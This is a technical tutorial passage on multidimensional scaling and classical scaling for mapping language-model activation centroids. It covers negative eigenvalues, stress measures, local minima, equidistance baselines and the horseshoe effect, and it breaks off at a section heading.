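Some dissimilarity matrices do not match any arrangement of points in Euclidean space, however many dimensions are allowed. In classical scaling, these matrices give $B$ negative eigenvalues. *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (De las Heras Santos, Falcó and Muñoz Almaraz, 2026) restates the classical theorem that a matrix of distances is Euclidean exactly when $B$ has no negative eigenvalues, and that the number of positive eigenvalues is then the number of dimensions the points need.

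Distances between centroids always pass this test. Similarity ratings may fail it, and so may cross-validated distances, because their errors differ from pair to pair. Since a negative eigenvalue has no real square root, classical scaling leaves it out, and this distorts the map in the opposite way from leaving out a positive one. If $u_{ik}$ is the entry for condition $i$ in eigenvector $k$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance in the map, then

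$$D_{ij}^2-d_{ij}^2=\sum_{k\ \text{left out}}\lambda_k\,(u_{ik}-u_{jk})^2 .$$

Leaving out a positive eigenvalue makes distances too short, and leaving out a negative one makes them too long.

Mardia and Riley illustrate this with journey times between five railway stations in Yorkshire, including the wait for the train. Headingley to Leeds takes 23 minutes and Leeds to York 31, but Headingley to York takes 71, more than the two combined. No points in any Euclidean space can have those distances. The eigenvalues are 3210, 1439, 61, 0 and −964. In the two-dimensional map, Leeds and York are 45.5 units apart instead of 31, almost entirely because the map leaves out the eigenvalue of −964. Headingley and Horsforth are 7.1 apart instead of 11, mainly because it leaves out the eigenvalue of 61.

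Classical scaling can produce a map without revealing that some eigenvalues are negative. Mardia and Riley show that the largest eigenvalue is always positive, so the method can always produce at least a one-dimensional map. *ClassicalMDS*, in the Python library scikit-learn, returns only the eigenvalues for the dimensions the user requested, so a user has to compute the full set to check for negative ones.

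There is still a reason to use $B$ when the data are not Euclidean. The dissimilarities determine the off-diagonal entries of such a matrix only once its diagonal is chosen. De las Heras Santos and colleagues prove that double-centring gives the smallest possible matrix by every measure of size in a large family, including the square root of the sum of squared entries. Their theorem justifies the choice of matrix but does not reduce the distortion in a two-dimensional map.

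### A common mistake with cosine distance

Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors. Classical scaling first squares its input distances, so entering cosine distance as an ordinary distance squares it again.

Three unit vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees show the effect. The middle vector is 1 unit from each of the others, which are 1.73 apart, so the correct map is a flattened triangle. The cosine distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The two shorter distances add up to only 1, so no map can reproduce all three, and classical scaling returns eigenvalues of about 1.13 and −0.21. After dropping the negative one, it puts the three points on a straight line with the middle one halfway. Someone looking for an ordered scale would probably accept this line as one, even though the vectors lie on an arc.

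Differences in notation make the mistake easier, because whether the entries of $D$ should be squared before double-centring depends on how they are defined. Torgerson's method squares them. *A Unifying Probabilistic Perspective for Spectral Dimensionality Reduction* (2010) defines the dissimilarities as squared distances, so its formula is $-\tfrac12HDH$, with no further squaring. Diaconis and colleagues also double-centre without squaring in their analysis of a simple voting model, where the dissimilarity is 1 minus a similarity, as cosine distance is.

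The scikit-learn function accepts cosine distance by name and treats it as a distance. To get the right geometry, a researcher can enter the square root of the cosine distance, or scale the vectors to unit length and use Euclidean distance. The two maps differ only in size, by a factor of √2. Correlation distance needs the same treatment.

Cross-validated distances are also already squared, so they should go straight to the double-centring step. Squaring them again is a worse mistake here because some are negative. An estimate of −20, which suggests that two conditions are about the same, would become 400 and push them far apart on the map.

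### Fitting distances by stress

Metric MDS gives up the algebraic solution and fits the distances directly. It starts with the points in some arrangement and moves them to reduce the raw stress,

$$\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-D_{ij})^2 ,$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the original dissimilarity and $d_{ij}$ is the distance in the map. Unlike a projection, the result can make distances longer as well as shorter. Four conditions that are all 1 unit from one another need three dimensions. The flat map with the lowest raw stress is a square with sides of about 0.85 and diagonals of about 1.21. A reader might take it for a two-by-two grid, although no pair of conditions is closer than any other.

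Raw stress depends on the units: doubling every activation multiplies it by four. The measure of misfit from Kruskal's *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis* (1964), now often called Stress-1, does not:

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-t_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}} .$$

In metric MDS the target $t_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity. In nonmetric MDS the targets must never decrease as the dissimilarities increase, and within that constraint they are as close as possible to the current map distances. Monotone regression finds these targets by ordering the pairs from least to most dissimilar. Wherever a map distance is smaller than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average. If the average is now out of order with its neighbours, the method includes them in the average too.

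Suppose the current map is the 3 by 4 rectangle but the original dissimilarities rank one of the diagonals below one of the long sides:

| Pair, from least to most dissimilar | Map distance | Target |
|---|---|---|
| barks, barked | 3 | 3 |
| does not bark, did not bark | 3 | 3 |
| barks, does not bark | 4 | 4 |
| barks, did not bark | 5 | 4.5 |
| barked, did not bark | 4 | 4.5 |
| barked, does not bark | 5 | 5 |

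Only two pairs are out of order, and the distance for each differs from its target by 0.5. Stress-1 is therefore $\sqrt{0.5/100}$, or about 0.07. The program then moves the points to bring their distances closer to the targets, computes new targets, and repeats.

Nonmetric MDS makes sense for human ratings, where a gap between 2 and 4 on the scale may not mean twice as much as a gap between 2 and 3. For distances between activation vectors, it discards information that the researcher has. With few conditions, it can also produce a badly misleading map. In the original eight-sentence box, any two sentences that agree on negation are closer together than any two that disagree. A map that puts all four affirmative sentences at one point and all four negated sentences at another preserves that order, because ties are allowed. Its stress is therefore zero, even though it doesn't show tense or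 number at all.

### Majorization, local minima and restarts

Most current programs reduce stress with an algorithm called SMACOF, which de Leeuw and Mair describe in *Multidimensional Scaling Using Majorization*, along with their software for it. Stress is awkward to minimise because it rises and falls many times as the coordinates change. At each step, the algorithm builds a simple bowl-shaped function that is never below the stress and equals it at the current map. It then moves to the bottom of the bowl, where the stress cannot be higher than before.

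When all pairs have equal weight and the map is centred on the origin, each step has a simple form:

$$x_i^{\text{new}}=\frac1n\sum_{j\neq i}D_{ij}\,\frac{x_i-x_j}{d_{ij}} .$$

Each term is an arrow pointing from condition $j$ towards condition $i$, with length $D_{ij}$. If the map fits perfectly, the arrows average to the current position of condition $i$, so nothing moves. Nonmetric MDS uses the targets $t_{ij}$ in place of $D_{ij}$.

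The algorithm never raises the stress, so it can stop in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change improves even though a better one exists. For example, if A, B and C belong at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the algorithm starts with C between A and B, it stops with A at 0, C at 4/3 and B at 5/3, where the raw stress is 4/3. The correct order has a stress of zero, but to reach it B and C would have to pass through each other, which raises the stress on the way. On a plane, points can go around one another, but local minima still occur. Jan de Leeuw's book *Least Squares Euclidean Multidimensional Scaling* works through an example with three separate minima.

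The standard precaution against local minima is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the map with the lowest stress. Starting from the classical solution instead makes the result reproducible, but it can still lead to a local minimum. The defaults in scikit-learn's *MDS* have changed. Since version 1.9 it uses one random start instead of four, and version 1.10 is to start from the classical solution, so two researchers who both used the default settings may have run different procedures. By default, the function also reports raw stress for metric MDS and Stress-1 for nonmetric MDS, so researchers who report a stress value should specify which measure they used.

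In nonmetric mode, scikit-learn treats a dissimilarity of zero as missing. A researcher who sets negative cross-validated distances to zero would therefore exclude from the fit the pairs estimated to be most alike.

### Reading a Shepard diagram

A Shepard diagram is a scatter plot with one dot for each pair of conditions, so eight conditions give 28 dots. The horizontal axis shows the original dissimilarity between the two conditions, and the vertical axis shows their distance in the map. If the map reproduces the dissimilarities exactly, every dot lies on the diagonal. Dots below the diagonal are pairs that are too close together in the map, and dots above it are pairs that are too far apart.

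For the eight-sentence box with steps of 3, 2 and 1, the best flat projection leaves out number. Its Shepard diagram has four dots at each of seven places:

| Properties that differ | Original distance | Map distance |
|---|---|---|
| number | 1.00 | 0 |
| tense | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| tense, number | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| negation | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| negation, number | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| negation, tense | 3.61 | 3.61 |
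| all three | 3.74 | 3.61 |

The larger distances are nearly right, but the four smallest have disappeared. Someone who looked only at the map could not tell which of its short distances to trust. The diagram makes the problem obvious, and labelling the worst dots identifies the affected pairs. The next section discusses how much misfit a map can have and still be useful.

Metric MDS would not put the singular and plural sentences on the same point. Moving two coincident points slightly apart immediately reduces the error for that pair, and there is always a direction in which the other errors don't cancel the gain. But tense and negation already use both of the map's dimensions, so the gap between singular and plural would have to run along a direction that also represents something else. Classical scaling is therefore the better choice for a claim about parallel displacements or a straight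 line, because it is a projection and keeps parallel edges parallel and straight lines straight. However, it can also make edges look parallel or lines look straight when they are not.

The dots can also form a curve. If they rise steeply and then level off, the map compresses the large distances relative to the small ones. A curve is acceptable in nonmetric MDS because only the order matters. The diagram for nonmetric MDS usually also shows the targets as a rising staircase, and the vertical gaps between the dots and the staircase are the errors that go into the stress. A staircase with only one or two steps is a warning that the map may have collapsed. The collapsed map of the eight sentences would have just two levels, at zero and at the distance between the two points.

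### What the axes don't mean

*Functional Multidimensional Scaling* (2025) notes that the classical problem has no unique solution, because shifting, rotating or reflecting a map leaves its distances unchanged. The same is true of metric MDS. In nonmetric MDS the map's size is also arbitrary, because enlarging the map enlarges the targets in proportion and leaves Stress-1 unchanged.

Classical scaling and PCA fix the rotation by putting the direction of greatest variance first, but the sign of each axis remains arbitrary. In the rectangle, the horizontal axis corresponds to negation only because the effect of negation (4) is larger than that of tense (3). If tense had the larger effect, the axes would swap. If the two effects were equal, any rotation of the map would be an equally good solution, and when they are nearly equal, changing a few prompts can rotate the axes by a large angle. In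 a map made by reducing stress, the horizontal axis may have no significance unless the program rotates the result afterwards.

A label such as "valence" on the horizontal axis needs its own evidence. A researcher can find the direction in the map that best matches independent ratings of the conditions, which may not be horizontal, and report how well it fits. A good fit means little when there are few conditions. With three conditions, for example, two coordinates and a constant can match any ratings exactly, unless the points lie on a line.

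The same freedom makes it risky to compare two plots by eye. If the months run clockwise at layer 10 and anticlockwise at layer 20, the representation may not have changed between the layers. Unequal axis scales can also make a circle look like an ellipse or the 3 by 4 rectangle look like a square, so a unit should have the same length on both axes.

Before comparing two maps, a researcher should align them. The example code in scikit-learn's *Multi-dimensional scaling* rescales and rotates its maps for this purpose. The usual method is Procrustes analysis, which finds the shift $c$, the rotation or reflection $R$ and the scale factor $s$ that bring the points $y_i$ of one map as close as possible to the points $x_i$ of the other:

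$$\min_{s,R,c}\ \sum_i\lVert x_i-(s\,Ry_i+c)\rVert^2 .$$

The remaining gaps show how much the two arrangements differ. On a plane, the alignment can adjust four quantities: two for the shift, one for the angle and one for the size. A map of four conditions has only eight coordinates, so even unrelated maps of this size can look fairly similar once aligned.

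## Checking what two dimensions leave out

A flat map of three conditions always fits perfectly, whatever the model has learned, because any three points lie in a plane. Its stress is zero and it keeps 100 percent of the variance. Each further condition can add one dimension. Subtracting the mean from $n$ centroids leaves vectors that sum to zero, so any $n-1$ of them determine the last. Eight conditions can therefore need seven dimensions, and twelve months can need eleven.

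If the centroids occupy fewer dimensions than their number allows, that is already a finding. Eight points can span up to seven dimensions, but the box of eight sentences needs only three, one for each grammatical property. Before interpreting a shape in a two-dimensional map, a researcher should find out how many dimensions the centroids occupy and how much of their spread the map leaves out.

### When all the distances are equal

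The worst case for a flat map is a set of conditions that are all equally far apart. If every distance is $\delta$, the double-centred matrix from classical scaling is

$$B=\frac{\delta^2}{2}\left(I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{T}\right).$$

If $n$ centroids are all a distance $\delta$ apart, the Gram matrix of the centered centroids has $n-1$ eigenvalues of $\delta^2/2$ and one of zero. The $n-1$ dimensions hold equal shares of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot keeps $2/(n-1)$ of it. The best two-dimensional projection of any $n$ centroids keeps at least this share, because the two largest eigenvalues can't be smaller than the average of all $n-1$.

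| Conditions | Least variance that the best two dimensions can keep |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% |
| 8 | 28.6% |
| 12 | 18.2% |
| 23 | 9.1% |
| 171 | 1.2% |

A figure of 30 percent is thus close to the minimum for eight conditions but far above it for 171 emotions.

With equal eigenvalues, the choice of which two dimensions to draw is arbitrary. For twelve equidistant months, one valid solution places the months in an evenly spaced ring in calendar order, with month $k$ at coordinates proportional to $\cos(2\pi k/12)$ and $\sin(2\pi k/12)$. A ring in alphabetical order is equally valid, and so is a map with the months in two separate clusters. Each of these maps keeps 18.2 percent of the variance. In practice, rounding or sampling error determines which one the software returns.

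Random error is unlikely to put twelve months in calendar order, but a very weak calendar effect could do it. Suppose the two dimensions of the calendar ring have eigenvalues 10 percent larger than those of the other nine dimensions. Classical scaling would always keep those two, and the map would show a perfect ring with January 3.9 times as far from July as from February. In the full space, January would be only 1.5 percent farther from July than from February. The ring would be real, but it would describe very little of how the months differ, and the only sign of this would be the variance explained, 19.6 percent.

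### Regular shapes from stress

Metric MDS spreads equidistant conditions evenly over the map. De Leeuw and Stoop (1984), in *Upper Bounds for Kruskal's Stress*, showed that Stress-1 has upper bounds that depend on the arrangement of the points, and they expected its minimisation to favour regular shapes. It is easy to see why when every pair has the same target distance. At the best map size, the stress is

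$$S=\sqrt{1-\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{\overline{d^2}}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance in the map and $\overline{d^2}$ is the average squared distance. The more nearly equal the map distances are, the lower the stress.

For eight equidistant conditions, a regular octagon has a stress of 0.312. A ring of seven with the eighth condition in the middle has a slightly lower stress, 0.308. A reader might easily take the middle condition for a neutral or typical case, although it is no more central than any other. With twelve conditions, a ring of ten around two points and a ring of eleven around one both have a stress of about 0.348, compared with 0.355 for a single ring.

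Buja, Logan and colleagues (1994) worked out how the points are arranged when the number of conditions is very large (*Inequalities and Positive-Definite Functions Arising from a Problem in Multidimensional Scaling*). On a line, the points are evenly spaced. In a plane, they fill a disc that gets denser towards the edge, with half of the points in the outermost quarter of its area. In three or more dimensions, they cover only the surface of a sphere.

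The project began after someone accidentally scrambled a good dataset before it went into a three-dimensional MDS, and the points came out spread over a sphere. Buja and colleagues later heard of the same experience from several other people, and they sum up the problem as "garbage in, structure out". They also argue, under idealised conditions, that independent random dissimilarities with a common average lead to the same shapes. Since real data combine structure with noise, they expect the noise to pull real maps towards these shapes too.

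Programs for nonmetric MDS treat tied dissimilarities differently. Some allow tied pairs to have different distances in the map, so any map of exactly equidistant conditions has zero stress. Others require tied pairs to have equal distances. Dexter, Rollwagen-Bollens and Bollens (2018), in *The trouble with stress*, found that authors rarely report which rule they used. Distances between activation vectors are seldom exactly tied, but if they are nearly equal, the order that nonmetric MDS is designed to preserve may be mostly noise.

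### Why activations can be nearly equidistant

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost equidistant. If each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently with unit variance, two random centroids are on average 90.5 units apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. The best two-dimensional map of eight such centroids keeps about 30 percent of the variance, barely more than the minimum possible for eight points. Sampling error adds a random vector to each condition's average, so it pushes real conditions towards equidistance as well.

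Training can have a similar effect. When a classifier with equally common classes trains until its error is almost zero, the vectors within each class tend to converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equidistant. Researchers call this neural collapse. A language model's situation is comparable when it predicts the next token after a long passage, because the same passage rarely recurs in the training data with a different continuation. But language models still represent similarities of meaning, which full collapse would erase.

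In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this conflict using small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In their simplest experiment, the inputs described red or blue circles, squares, triangles and stars. Each of the 800 inputs contained a unique number and specific variants such as "dark red" and "small circle". The network had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels did not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

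During training, Zhao and colleagues computed the inner products between the final-layer vectors of all the inputs and correlated them with two predictions. One prediction was based on how many attributes two inputs share, and the other only on whether they have the same label. The correlation with shared attributes rose early, to nearly 1 in some models, and then fell. The correlation with labels rose throughout training. Pairs of inputs with the same label also share both attributes, so clustering by label alone could have produced some of the early correlation. The researchers repeated the analysis without those pairs and found the same rise and fall.

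If the eight class centroids matched each prediction exactly, their maps would differ as follows. The box of eight sentences is included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Variance in each of the seven dimensions (%) | Kept by two |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-sentence box | 64, 29, 7, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 93% |
| Shared colour and shape | 40, 20, 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 60% |
| Equidistant labels | 14.3 in each | 28.6% |

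Even the arrangement by colour and shape doesn't fit in a plane. The first dimension separates red from blue, but shape takes up three more, and the plot's second dimension is an arbitrary direction within those three. It could place circle, square, triangle and star at equal intervals along a line, although the shapes have no order.

Two more complex toy languages gave broadly similar results, but in both, some differences among the labels remained visible at the end of training. The convergence towards equidistance was generally strongest near the output, and earlier layers could still show the semantic structure. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. The toy models were trained on the same data for 10,000 epochs, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only a few times. The theory also requires at least as many dimensions as labels, and a language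 model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its number of dimensions. Still, these experiments give good reason to check for equidistance, particularly in the last layers.

Zhao and colleagues also used a direct measure of equidistance, which needs only the matrix $B$:

$$E=\left\lVert \frac{B}{\lVert B\rVert_F}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\left(I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{T}\right)\right\rVert_F .$$

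The subscript $F$ denotes the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $E$ is zero when the centroids are exactly equidistant, about 0.04 for eight random centroids in 4,096 dimensions, and 0.96 for the eight-sentence box.

### What a linear projection guarantees

Principal component analysis and classical scaling of Euclidean distances both produce linear projections, so some features of their maps carry over to the full space. Let the columns of $V$ be the two map axes, each with length 1 and at right angles to the other. An activation vector $x$ then appears at $y=V^{T}x$. If a straight line in the map has all of group A on the side where $w\cdot y>b$ and all of group B on the other, then

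$$w\cdot y=w\cdot(V^{T}x)=(Vw)\cdot x ,$$

so a flat boundary at right angles to $Vw$ separates the same groups in the full space.

Groups that are separate in the full space can overlap in a map, as the singular and plural sentences do in the flat map of the box. Overlap is therefore no evidence that a model fails to distinguish two groups.

If two displacements are the same vector in the full space, they have the same length and direction in any linear projection. But displacements that look identical in the map may be very different in the full space. Suppose two displacements are each 5 units long in the full space, and both appear in the map as arrows of length 1 pointing right. The map shows only 1 of the 25 units of squared length for each displacement. Because the other 24 are hidden, the true cosine between the displacements could be anywhere from −0.92 to 1.

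| In the map | In the full space |
|---|---|
| Two points are 3 units apart | The centroids are at least 3 units apart |
| Two points coincide | The centroids may be any distance apart |
| A line separates two groups | A flat boundary separates them |
| Two groups overlap | They may still be separable |
| Two displacements differ | They differ |
| Two displacements match | They may differ |
| Three points do not lie on a line | The centroids do not lie on a line |
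| Three points lie on a line | The centroids may not |

A projection can establish that two groups are separable, but it can only rule out, not confirm, that displacements are parallel or that points lie on a straight line. These rules don't apply to maps made by reducing stress, which can lengthen distances and bend lines. They also apply only to the centroids or activation vectors in the plot, so a boundary between eight averages may not separate new sentences.

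### Why separation is weak evidence

The only positive claim a projection can support is that groups of conditions are separated, but separation is almost automatic in the full space. If $n$ centroids span all $n-1$ dimensions, they are in general position, and for any assignment of +1 or −1 to the centroids there is a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w\cdot\mu_i+b$ equals the number assigned to each centroid $\mu_i$. This is why a little noise makes every even split of the eight-sentence box possible, and the same holds for all 127 ways of dividing eight conditions into two groups.

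A wide gap between two groups also doesn't by itself show that the grouping is distinctive. If eight conditions are equidistant, every split into two groups of four leaves a gap of half the distance between any two conditions, so the split the researcher cares about is no cleaner than the other 34. She therefore needs to show that her grouping has a wider gap than other groupings of the same conditions.

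The same problem affects individual activation vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear decoder can separate 1,600 sentence vectors in general position under any labelling, even a random one. A perfect score on its training sentences is therefore uninformative.

Separation in a two-dimensional map is harder to get by chance. If no three of the eight points lie on a line, a straight line can produce 28 of the 127 possible splits into two groups, or 22 percent. For twelve points, it can produce 66 of 2,047, or about 3 percent. So it is moderately surprising if a grouping chosen in advance separates cleanly in a map of twelve conditions. These percentages don't apply if the researcher chose the grouping after seeing the map, or fitted the map to the labels.

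### Comparing the variance with a baseline

An eigenvalue plot shows the share of variance in each dimension, from largest to smallest, and should accompany any two-dimensional map from principal components or classical scaling. If the second and third shares are nearly equal, a different dimension could easily have been the vertical axis, and the researcher should also plot the third dimension. If all $n-1$ shares are similar, the conditions are close to equidistant and the map is mostly arbitrary. A sharp drop after the second dimension supports using a two-dimensional map, but it doesn't show whether the variation in those dimensions is related to the conditions or to something else, such as vector length.

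Because principal component analysis keeps as much variance as it can, it picks up the directions in which random error is largest. The minimum of $2/(n-1)$ is therefore too low as a noise baseline, sometimes by a wide margin. Suppose eight conditions don't differ at all, but half of the variation between prompts lies along a single direction and the other half is spread thinly over thousands. The first two components of the noisy centroids would then keep roughly 60 percent of the variance. A researcher who compared this with the minimum of 28.6 percent would wrongly conclude that the conditions have a strong two-dimensional structure.

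A fairer baseline uses random centroids with the same covariance as the real prompts and the same number of prompts per condition. Shuffling the condition labels among the prompts, which a later section discusses, gives a similar baseline without requiring a model of the noise.

### Comparing the stress with random data

Many authors judge stress by Kruskal's 1964 rule of thumb, in which 0.20 is poor, 0.10 fair, 0.05 good and 0.025 excellent. But the value depends on the type of MDS. In *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022) made two-dimensional maps of the same eight intelligence-test items with different types of MDS. When the map distances had to be proportional to the dissimilarities, the stress was 0.227, which is poor on Kruskal's scale. When the distances only had to preserve the order of the dissimilarities, it was 0.015, below his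 benchmark for excellent.

Stress also rises with the number of points. Dexter and colleagues took random subsets of 5 to 100 samples from a long series of plankton counts and made a nonmetric map of each. Stress increased steeply up to about 20 samples and much more slowly beyond 30 or 40. It fell with each added dimension. Simulated data showed the same pattern.

With few conditions, the usual warning levels can therefore be useless. Under a widely cited guideline in ecology, stress of 0.35 to 0.40 is a sign that the points are placed almost at random. But a two-dimensional nonmetric map of eight conditions can always reach 0.308 or less, because the points can be placed in the ring of seven around one whatever the data, and equal target distances never violate the required order. Eight conditions with no structure would never trigger the warning unless the program stopped in a poor local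 minimum.

High stress can also be misleading. Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, generated noisy data from known two-dimensional arrangements of 6 to 100 points. Beyond ten points, adding more raised the stress but generally brought the map closer to the true arrangement, because the method had more distances to average out the errors.

A better standard is the stress of random data with the same number of points. According to Dexter and colleagues, the most extensive tables of these values are those that Sturrock and Rocha published in 2000, based on more than 500,000 random matrices. The tables give average stress and 95 percent intervals for up to 100 points in one, two and three dimensions. A program can also generate such values for other types of MDS. Mair and colleagues did this for nine ratings of managers, whose map had a stress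 of 0.241. Their cutoff was 0.22, two standard deviations below the average for random data, so the map's stress was within the range expected by chance.

Passing this test proves little, however, because almost any real dataset has more structure than independent random numbers. Dexter and colleagues recommend shuffling the actual data instead, in a way that preserves its basic properties. They tried this on two simulated ecological communities whose maps both had stress above 0.2. The community with strong associations between species had far lower stress than its shuffled versions, while the one with only weak associations had stress indistinguishable from that of its shuffled versions.

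Shuffling each of the 4,096 activation coordinates separately among the conditions destroys correlations between coordinates and usually makes the centroids nearly equidistant. Prompt-to-prompt noise is correlated across coordinates, so even conditions that don't truly differ could beat this baseline. Shuffling whole activation vectors between conditions avoids this problem.

Comparisons between maps also need equal numbers of points. *Maintenance and transformation of representational formats during working memory prioritization*, a study of brain recordings, compared the stress of neural representations while people viewed items and while they held them in memory. Because some trials had been lost, the researchers randomly removed items from the larger set until the numbers matched, and repeated this 100 times. A comparison of two models with different numbers of conditions would need the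 same matching.

### Error for each condition and further dimensions

A good overall fit can hide a badly placed condition. For a projection, the share of condition $i$'s squared distance from the overall mean that the map keeps is

$$q_i=\frac{\lambda_1u_{i1}^2+\lambda_2u_{i2}^2}{\sum_k\lambda_ku_{ik}^2},$$

where $u_{ik}$ is its entry in eigenvector $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue. A condition 5 units from the mean that appears only half a unit from the centre of the map has a share of 1 percent. It looks average but is actually distinctive in a way the map doesn't show. Printing each point in a shade that reflects $q_i$ makes such cases easy to spot. For a stress-based map, the equivalent is the sum of a condition's squared errors over all its pairs.

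Researchers can also refit the map with more dimensions. *If painters give you lemons, squeeze the knowledge out of them*, a study of how people perceive painted citrus fruit, plotted the stress of maps with one to six dimensions alongside the average for shuffled data. Stress falls with every added dimension even for random data, so this comparison is more informative than the common practice of looking for an "elbow", the point beyond which extra dimensions hardly reduce the stress.

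Adding a dimension only to get stress below a threshold is less useful. When Dexter and colleagues added a third dimension for their own plankton data, stress fell below 0.2, but the extra dimension added little and obscured the main trends. A two-dimensional plot with its error stated, along with a second plot of the next two dimensions, may be easier to read than a three-dimensional plot. A dimension with a small eigenvalue can still be important, because a direction with little variance can have a large effect on the model's output.

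## Telling a ring or arch from the effect of a smooth ordering

Items on a single ordered scale, such as years or political positions from left to right, often form an arch in a two-dimensional map, and further components add waves. Both shapes can arise just because neighbours on the scale are similar and the similarity fades gradually with distance along it, so neither requires a second variable or a cycle.

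Diaconis and colleagues credit the discovery of this arch to David Kendall, who was trying to put archaeological finds in order. Ecologists call it the horseshoe effect, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect. In activation plots, the ends of the horseshoe can curl towards each other, which makes an ordered scale look like a ring with a gap.

### Votes in the House of Representatives

Diaconis and colleagues analysed how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 roll calls in 2005. They measured the distance $d$ between two members as roughly the share of roll calls on which the two disagreed. They trusted small distances more than large ones, so they replaced $d$ with $1-e^{-d}$, which is almost equal to $d$ when $d$ is small but levels off as $d$ grows. In the resulting three-dimensional map, each party formed a horseshoe.

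To explain the shape, they built a model of voting with a single political scale from 0 to 1 and members spaced evenly along it. Each bill has a cut-point on the scale. Members to the left of it vote one way and members to the right vote the other, so two members disagree only on bills whose cut-point falls between them. If cut-points are equally likely everywhere on the scale, $d$ is the separation between the two members.

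The researchers then double-centred the matrix of $1-e^{-d}$ and worked out its eigenvectors for a large number of members. Apart from a small constant, the first two components for a member at position $x$ are proportional to

$$\sin\!\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\!\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big),$$

with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02 after scaling by the number of members. The sine runs from one end of the scale to the other, while the cosine separates the centrists from both extremes. Plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe, although the members differ in only one respect. The sine peaks about 7 percent of the way in from each end, so the tips of the horseshoe curl slightly inwards.

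The map of the real votes had two horseshoes because there were two parties. When Diaconis and colleagues put two such scales a fixed distance apart, the first component separated the parties and the next two each ordered one party. The eigenvalues of the real votes, 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063, fit this pattern.

The order along the two curves mostly agreed with published ratings of how liberal each member was. The exceptions included the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, who both had a liberal rating of 15 percent but ranked 248th and 373rd on the map. Each had taken the liberal side on three of the 20 votes used for the rating, but never on the same vote. An arch can therefore reflect a real ordering that doesn't quite match the variable a reader would use to label it.

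### An exact solution for the arch

A simpler version of the voting model has an exact solution. If we write each member's votes as a list of +½ and −½, two lists differ by 1 at every roll call on which the members disagree, so the squared Euclidean distance between them is the number of disagreements. Squared distance therefore grows in proportion to separation on the scale. Activations would behave the same way if each step along a scale changed a new set of features and left the earlier changes in place.

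For $n$ items with steps of length 1, this means

$$D_{ij}^2=|i-j| .$$

Items 1 and 2 are 1 unit apart, as are items 2 and 3, but items 1 and 3 are only √2 apart, so the step from 1 to 2 is perpendicular to the step from 2 to 3. Any two steps between consecutive items are perpendicular in the same way, so the $n$ items need all $n-1$ dimensions.

Classical scaling looks for vectors $u$ with $Bu=\lambda u$, where $B$ is the double-centred matrix. Any such $u$ with $\lambda>0$ sums to zero, so the equation reduces to

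$$-\tfrac12\sum_j|i-j|\,u_j+\text{constant}=\lambda u_i .$$

Write this equation for items $i-1$ and $i+1$, add the two, and subtract twice the equation for item $i$. The constant cancels, and so does every term of the sum except the one for $j=i$. What remains is

$$u_{i-1}+u_{i+1}=\Big(2-\frac1\lambda\Big)u_i .$$

Cosines satisfy this relation, because $\cos\theta(i-1)+\cos\theta(i+1)=2\cos\theta\,\cos\theta i$. The two ends of the scale allow only waves that are level there, which gives

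$$u_{ik}=\sqrt{\tfrac2n}\,\cos\frac{\pi k(i-\frac12)}{n},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{4\sin^2(\pi k/2n)},\qquad k=1,\dots,n-1 .$$

The eigenvalues add up to $(n^2-1)/6$, so when there are many items, component $k$ accounts for a fraction $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance: 60.8 percent for the first, 15.2 percent for the second, 6.8 percent for the third and 3.8 percent for the fourth. A two-dimensional map therefore keeps 76 percent of the variance, far more than it would for equidistant conditions. A reader could easily take this as evidence for two meaningful axes.

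The coordinates in that map are $a\cos\theta$ and $\tfrac a2\cos2\theta$, where $\theta$ runs from 0 at one end of the scale to $\pi$ at the other and $a$ sets the size. Since $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, the points satisfy

$$y=\frac{x^2}{a}-\frac a2 ,$$

which is a parabola. The exponential distance that Diaconis and colleagues used does not give an exact parabola, because the tips curl inwards.

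The bend in the map is also present in the full space. The two ends of the parabola are at $(a,\tfrac a2)$ and $(-a,\tfrac a2)$, and the middle is at $(0,-\tfrac a2)$. The ends are $2a$ apart and each is $\sqrt2\,a$ from the middle, a ratio of √2. In the full space, the ends are $\sqrt n$ apart and each is $\sqrt{n/2}$ from the middle, which gives the same ratio. On a straight line the ratio would be 2. Position on the scale fully determines the vertical coordinate, so it is a mistake to read the vertical axis as a second variable. A researcher might label it "extremeness" or "uncertainty" because both ends score high and the middle scores low.

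If the activations lay on a straight line, the distance between them, rather than its square, would grow in proportion to their separation on the scale. The arch therefore shows that successive steps along the scale do not all point in the same direction in the representation.

Plotting other pairs of components gives other curves. For example, plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped wave. These are Lissajous curves, which a point traces when it swings back and forth in two directions at once.

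### Random walks, gene maps and brain recordings

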